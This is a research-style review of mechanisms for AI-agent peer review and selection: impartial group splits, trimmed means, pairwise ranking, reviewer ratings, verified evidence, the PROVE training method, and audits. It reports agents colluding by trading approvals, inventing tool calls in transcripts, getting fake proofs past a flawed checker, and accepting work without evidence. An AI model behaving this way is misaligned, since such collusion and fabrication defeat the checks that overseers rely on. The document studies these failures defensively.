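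When places are limited, a reviewer can gain by marking down its competitors. Impartial selection removes this gain by ensuring that no agent's report affects its own chance of a place. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, give a simple algorithm. With two groups and an even number of places, *k*, it works like this:

1. Split the agents into two groups at random.
2. Ignore any score that an agent gives to a member of its own group.
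3. Rank each group by the scores from the other group.
4. Select the top *k*/2 agents from each group.

An agent A in the first group gets a place if it ranks among the top *k*/2 in that group. Only the second group's scores determine this ranking, and the scores A gives affect only who wins in the second group. The split and the number of places don't depend on anyone's scores either, so A can't change its own chance of getting a place by changing the scores it gives.

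A therefore can't improve its own chances by sabotaging the agents it scores, because they don't compete with it for places. But the algorithm doesn't reward A for honesty, and an agent that is careless or biased against outsiders can still give unfair scores.

The random split matters because no fixed rule can be impartial and still guarantee a reasonable result. Suppose A and B vote for each other, there is one place, and a fixed impartial rule selects A. If B withdraws its vote, the rule must still reject B, because B's report can't affect its own chance of selection. The place then goes to an agent with no votes, although B has one. Alon and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of places smaller than the number of agents.

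With two random groups, the selected agents have on average at least a quarter as many votes as the best possible selection. About half of the votes go unused because the voter and candidate are in the same group, and dividing the places equally can lose up to half of the rest. With many places and more groups, the guaranteed share approaches 100%. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) describes another extension, which considers votes from more groups as fewer candidates remain.

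Allies in opposite groups can still help each other. If A is in the first group and B in the second, each can give the other a top score and mark down the other's rivals. Neither hurts its own chances by doing this, since A and B don't compete for the same places. If an operator randomly splits 50 agents into two equal groups, a ring of five has members in both groups about 95% of the time.

No selection rule can fully solve this problem while making good use of the votes. Alon and colleagues prove it with a short argument about *n* agents and *k* places:

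- If nobody votes, at least two agents have a chance of at most *k*/(*n* − 1) of being selected.
- Let those two vote for each other. If the rule prevents pairs from gaining together, at least one of them, say A, is no more likely to be selected than before.
- Now A withdraws its vote. Its own chance can't change, so it is still at most *k*/(*n* − 1), although A is now the only agent with a vote.

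When eight agents compete for four places, the only agent with any support would have at most a 57% chance of being selected, compared with 50% in a lottery. An operator has to accept some risk of collusion or give up most of the information in the reviews.

If the operator knows which agents are likely allies, it can put them in the same group. Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, point out that their version of the algorithm then prevents the allies from gaining together, because they can't review each other or change how many places their group receives. But the operator needs a correct list of likely allies, and specialists in the same group can't review each other's work.

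Impartial selection can also reject good work when every agent is honest. Suppose eight agents are split into two groups of four, and two are selected from each group. If three of the best four agents are in the same group, one of them loses its place to a weaker agent in the other group.

| How the best four agents are split | Probability | How many of them lose a place |
|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 36/70 (51%) | 0 |
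| Three and one | 32/70 (46%) | 1 |
| Four and none | 2/70 (3%) | 2 |

On average, the split excludes about 0.5 of the best four agents. The best two are still selected if the scores are accurate, because each is always among the top two in its group. The share of top agents excluded is smaller in larger pools. With 100 agents and 25 places, an equal split would exclude about 1.7 of the best 25 on average.

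Aziz and colleagues reduce this loss by giving more places to groups that score better. Each agent divides one point among the agents it reviews, all outside its own group, and a group's share of all the points determines its share of the places. The method remains impartial because each agent's whole point goes to other groups, so the way an agent divides it cannot change its own group's share.

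In one example, eight agents in four groups compete for five places. The groups earn 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55 places, and a lottery turns these into whole numbers. Every group gets one place, and the strongest group has about a 55% chance of getting the fifth. This method needs at least three groups, because with two equal groups, each receives all of the other's points and so always gets half of the places.

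### Changing how scores count

Dropping each paper's highest and lowest scores limits the influence of a single extreme reviewer. In the opening example, this lets the outsider's stronger paper win 6.5 to 6.0.

The protection fails once two allies review the ring member's paper. Its scores are then 6, 6, 10 and 10, so its trimmed mean is 8.0. That is higher than the outsider's sabotaged score and equal to what the outsider's paper would have scored without sabotage. With four allies in a pool of 50, random assignment gives a paper at least two allied reviewers about 3% of the time. If the conference grants 30% of allies' bids, this happens at least 35% of the time.

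In Li and colleagues' simulation, trimming removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50. The rest probably remained because even one ally can raise a trimmed mean. Suppose honest scores are 5, 6, 6 and 8. Dropping the highest and lowest gives a trimmed mean of 6. If an ally replaces the reviewer who gave the 5 and reports a 10, trimming drops the 10 and one 6. The remaining scores are 6 and 8, so the trimmed mean rises to 7.

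Trimming can also hurt unusual work, because it removes an outlying high score whether the score reflects an expert's enthusiasm or an ally's favour. If three reviewers give a paper 5 and the only specialist gives it 10, its mean is 6.25, enough to beat a paper with four 6s. After trimming, its score is 5.0 and it ranks below that paper.

Adding reviewers does not reliably reduce collusion. Li and colleagues found that cutting the panel from four reviewers to two raised the success rate of a five-member colluding ring from 30% to 46% when allies could bid on what to review. But adding reviewers didn't help once agents could also sabotage each other, and it helps little when the reviewers make the same mistakes.

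### Comparing papers in pairs

A reviewer can also compare two papers and choose the better one, which leaves it no score to inflate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *From Replication to Redesign*, had GPT-4o mini compare random pairs of papers from ICLR 2024. They combined the results with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper a quality value θ and sets the probability that paper *i* beats paper *j* at

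1/(1 + e^(−(θ_*i* − θ_*j*))).

A paper whose value is one unit higher than another's wins their comparison about 73% of the time. A program chooses the values that best fit all the comparisons, then ranks the papers. The 7,158 papers could form more than 25 million pairs, but comparing fewer than 2% of them was enough for a good ranking.

The accepted papers later received an average of 20.00 citations. When three copies of the model reviewed each paper and a fourth turned their reviews into a rating, the accepted papers averaged 11.41, because most ratings were 6 or 7 and barely distinguished the papers. Papers accepted by the human reviewers averaged 19.36, and a random selection averaged 8.56.

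Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the gains came with a bias against some kinds of work. The pairwise system accepted 12% of papers on learning theory, compared with 50% under human review. Its top papers were also closer in topic to other submissions at the conference, and 37.2% came from ten institutions, compared with 26.7% of the papers that people placed in the top tiers. Zhang and colleagues extracted only titles, abstracts, captions and main text, so hiding author lists may not remove a preference for well-known institutions.

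The system rejected 41 of the 86 papers that human reviewers had chosen for oral presentation, the highest tier. A system with a high average can therefore still reject work that experts considered outstanding. Some of these rejections may not have been mistakes, since human committees also disagree often.

The experiment had no colluders. In principle, pairwise comparison should reduce their influence, because with 100,000 comparisons each paper would appear in about 28, and one dishonest choice would affect only one of these. However, an agent that compares an ally's paper with an outsider's can raise the ally's and lower the outsider's with a single verdict. If every reviewer runs on the same model, more comparisons also make that model's bias more consistent.

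### Rating reviewers by their record

A decision-maker could give more weight to reviewers with a good record. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* with six Gemini-2.5-Flash reviewers. Each had a fixed character, such as a careful expert, a harsh critic or a bluffer who only partly reads the paper. Three reviewers assessed each paper, and an area chair ranked their reviews. The top-ranked reviewer gained 100 rating points, the bottom-ranked reviewer lost 100 and the middle one's rating did not change. Each version of the experiment ran for 30 rounds with two papers per round.

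| Who saw the ratings | Correct decisions | Accepted papers that deserved it | Deserving papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55% | 44% | 77% |
| The chair | 67% | 53% | 86% |
| The chair and the reviewers | 70% | 58% | 64% |

With only 60 decisions per version, even the rise from 55% to 67% could be due to chance. Showing reviewers their ratings slightly raised overall accuracy, but the chair then accepted fewer of the deserving papers (last column), which is still a concern for anyone who wants to protect strong work.

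Huang and colleagues found that reviewers who could see their ratings changed their tone and confidence more than the quality of their reviews. The bluffer and the critic regained some points this way. A rating based on the chair's opinion also rewards reviewers for writing what the chair likes, so a reviewer who correctly defends an unusual paper may lose points.

Rating reviewers by their agreement with each other creates a similar problem. Aziz and colleagues describe a US National Science Foundation pilot in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals and earned a bonus for matching the consensus. They argue that the bonus encouraged reviewers to guess what others would say.

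Rating reviewers can also give an agent a new reason to lie, because it may gain by lowering the influence of a reviewer who dislikes its work. *Peer Selection with Noisy Assessments* (2021) prevents this by splitting agents into two groups, each of which reviews only the other's work. A reviewer's weight depends only on scores for the papers it reviewed, so an agent can affect the weight of another reviewer only if both are in the same group and reviewed the same paper. That reviewer never assesses the agent's work, so changing its weight can't help the agent. Allies in opposite groups can still favour each other.

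### Requiring evidence for approval

A rule that a second agent must approve each change, like PyBot's, doesn't ensure that anyone examines the work. An operator can also require evidence, such as the results of hidden tests for code, the result from a proof checker for a formal proof, or the original data and a repeat of the main calculation for a data analysis.

The agents must not be able to change the check or fake its output. Luo and colleagues note that agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face invented tool calls in their transcripts. They suggest signed tool outputs, which carry a code that the agent can't forge, and logs that agents can add to but not edit. These measures protect the record, but the check itself can still be wrong. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a flaw in the checker let agents get fake proofs accepted.

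When a program can check whether the evidence has arrived, the simplest safeguard is to block any approval without it. In the pair game, this would have ended unsupported acceptance immediately, but it would also have blocked all the correct work because the log was too long to send through the channel. The operator therefore has to make sure honest agents can supply the required evidence.

The check must also tolerate harmless differences in formatting. Luo and colleagues cut each log into 50-character pieces and required 99% of the pieces to appear exactly in the messages. When the channel was long enough, 36.4% of the trained agents' apparently unsupported acceptances came after a complete log that failed this check only because of its formatting.

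Outside checks can protect unusual work from reviewers who share the same blind spots. A proof checker accepts a valid step even if no reviewer has seen it before. But it can't establish whether a theorem is important, and tests rarely show which of two working programs has the better design. The operator still needs reviewers for those questions.

### Training reviewers on verified evidence

PROVE, the training method by Luo and colleagues, changes the agents and leaves the game as it was. They still see feedback that often calls a compliant rejection wrong. During training, however, a separate reward adjusts the model's weights:

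| What the reviewer received | Reward for accepting | Reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, correct work | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, faulty work | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, a reviewer scores better by rejecting, however often its partner is right. The penalties discussed earlier, by contrast, have to grow as agents become more accurate. The reward also discourages blanket rejection, because a reviewer that has the log and judges correctly with probability *a* earns 2*a* − 1 on average, which is more than zero when *a* is above 1/2.

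The reward gives the reviewer less incentive to read the log. If 87% of the work is correct, a reviewer that accepts everything accompanied by a log earns 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 on average. Careful reading can add at most 0.26.

PROVE also assigns rewards to an agent's individual actions. A verdict gets its own reward, and a message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts. A private note gets the reward for the agent's next verdict, because it may influence that verdict. The calls in which an agent solves its own task earn +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

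Training runs each sequence of tasks four times and compares each action's score with the scores at the same point in the other runs. Suppose that at one point three runs produce rejections, which earn 0, and the fourth produces an unsupported acceptance, which earns −1. The mean is −0.25, so training makes the rejections more likely and the unsupported acceptance less likely. Giving each run a single total score would be less precise, since it could reward an unsupported acceptance in a run that otherwise went well.

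Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, then tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes each. With the short channel, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, and unsupported acceptances fell from 72.5% to 5.5% of verdicts. The agents solved their own tasks about as well as before training (86.5%, compared with 87.0%).

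The published percentages imply the following counts of accepted work:

| Accepted work | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Short channel, correct work | 124 of 174 | 10 of 174 |
| Short channel, faulty work | 21 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Long channel, correct work | 169 of 174 | 159 of 172 |
| Long channel, correct work with a complete log | 81 of 174 | 101 of 172 |
| Long channel, faulty work | 18 of 26 | 15 of 28 |

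With the long channel, correct acceptances based on a complete log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of all verdicts. But the agents accepted 92% of correct work, down from 97%, because they rejected work that arrived without its log.

Across both channels, the share of faulty work the agents rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%. Most of this gain came from the short channel, where the trained agents followed the rule and rejected nearly everything. With the long channel, they still accepted about half of the faulty work. PROVE is therefore strong evidence that training can make agents follow an evidence rule, but much weaker evidence that it makes them better at finding faults.

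The training also worked in other versions of the game. When Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or changed the message limit, both agents accepted in at most 1.7% of episodes, compared with 40% or more for untrained agents. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69.0%. Agents solved 80.8% of their tasks after four training updates that did not credit the task-solving calls, compared with 86.7% with that credit.

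One pair still colluded in one episode, apparently by trading approvals. After seven episodes of rejecting, one agent wrote in its notes that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine", and then accepted it. Both agents rejected again in the next episode.

These results come from one model in one game with a precise rule. Luo and colleagues say the method needs evidence a program can verify, so it doesn't suit decisions that depend on judgment, such as whether a research idea is original. The game also has no competing outsiders, so PROVE hasn't been shown to reduce sabotage.

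### Appeals and audits of rejections

An operator that audits only approvals won't find the good work its reviewers reject. It also teaches reviewers that rejection is safe, because only a wrong approval can bring a penalty. People should therefore check a random sample of both approvals and rejections, without seeing the original verdicts.

The sample has to be fairly large to find rare mistakes. If 2% of rejections are wrong, the auditors need to check 149 rejections to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. They can improve their odds by checking more of the submissions on which reviewers strongly disagreed, since unusual work may attract both very high and very low scores. But they should keep the random sample, because a panel with shared blind spots may reject a strong paper unanimously.

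Audits deter cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. In the earlier made-up case, an audit rate of 1% was too low to deter a member of a ring of five, but any rate above 2% would have worked. Punishment alone doesn't undo the damage, so the operator also has to review the affected submissions again. In one version of Li and colleagues' model, detection caught about 324 colluding pairs per run, but accepted value was still 35% lower than under honest review.

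An appeal lets the author point to a mistake that a random audit would probably miss. DeepMind's agents had no way to appeal when they found the fake proofs. A new reviewer should assess the appealed work without knowing the first verdict, and should come from a different model family if shared mistakes are likely. For code or proofs, the author can support the appeal with a test or a proof check.

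Appeals also give weak work a second chance. Suppose a panel accepts 60% of strong papers and 15% of weak ones, and every rejected author gets one independent appeal. Acceptance rises to 84% for strong papers and 28% for weak ones. If there are many more weak papers, most of the extra acceptances will go to them. Ring members can appeal too, and may be assigned an ally as a reviewer the second time. Requiring authors to identify a specific error would limit these problems, but would help less when the dispute is about originality or importance.

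### Which design addresses which problem

The table combines the experimental results with inferences from how each design works. "Shared bias" covers self-preference and mistakes that several reviewers have in common.

| Design | Reciprocal approval | Sabotage | Shared bias | Loss of unusual strong work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment with caps | Reduces it if caps are low | Limits access to chosen targets | Helps only if panels mix model families | May assign reviewers who don't understand the work |
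| No short review cycles | Stops direct exchanges within the period covered | Little effect | No effect | May exclude specialists |
| Hidden authorship | Reduces it unless allies use signals | Makes known rivals harder to target | Leaves most self-preference | Helps if the bias concerns the author, not the work |
| Two groups that judge each other | Allies in opposite groups can still trade | Removes the direct gain for oneself | No effect | Can lose good work through an uneven split |
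| Trimmed scores | Weakens one ally, fails against two | Weakens one saboteur | No effect | Can discard the only expert's high score |
| Pairwise comparison | Limits the effect of one verdict | Limits the effect of one verdict | Can make it more consistent | Favoured familiar topics in the ICLR test |
| Reviewer ratings | Depends on who rates the reviewers | Depends on who rates the reviewers | Can reward agreement with a biased majority | Can punish a reviewer who is right alone |
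| Tests and proof checkers | Block faulty work that fails the check | Help authors refute false claims of error | Reduce it where the check is sound | Protect correct work but can't judge importance |
| PROVE | Nearly ended mutual acceptance in the pair game | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Appeals and audits of rejections | Little effect unless audits include approvals | Can reverse unfair rejections | Help if the new reviewers are independent | Can recover rejected work, at the cost of more reviews |
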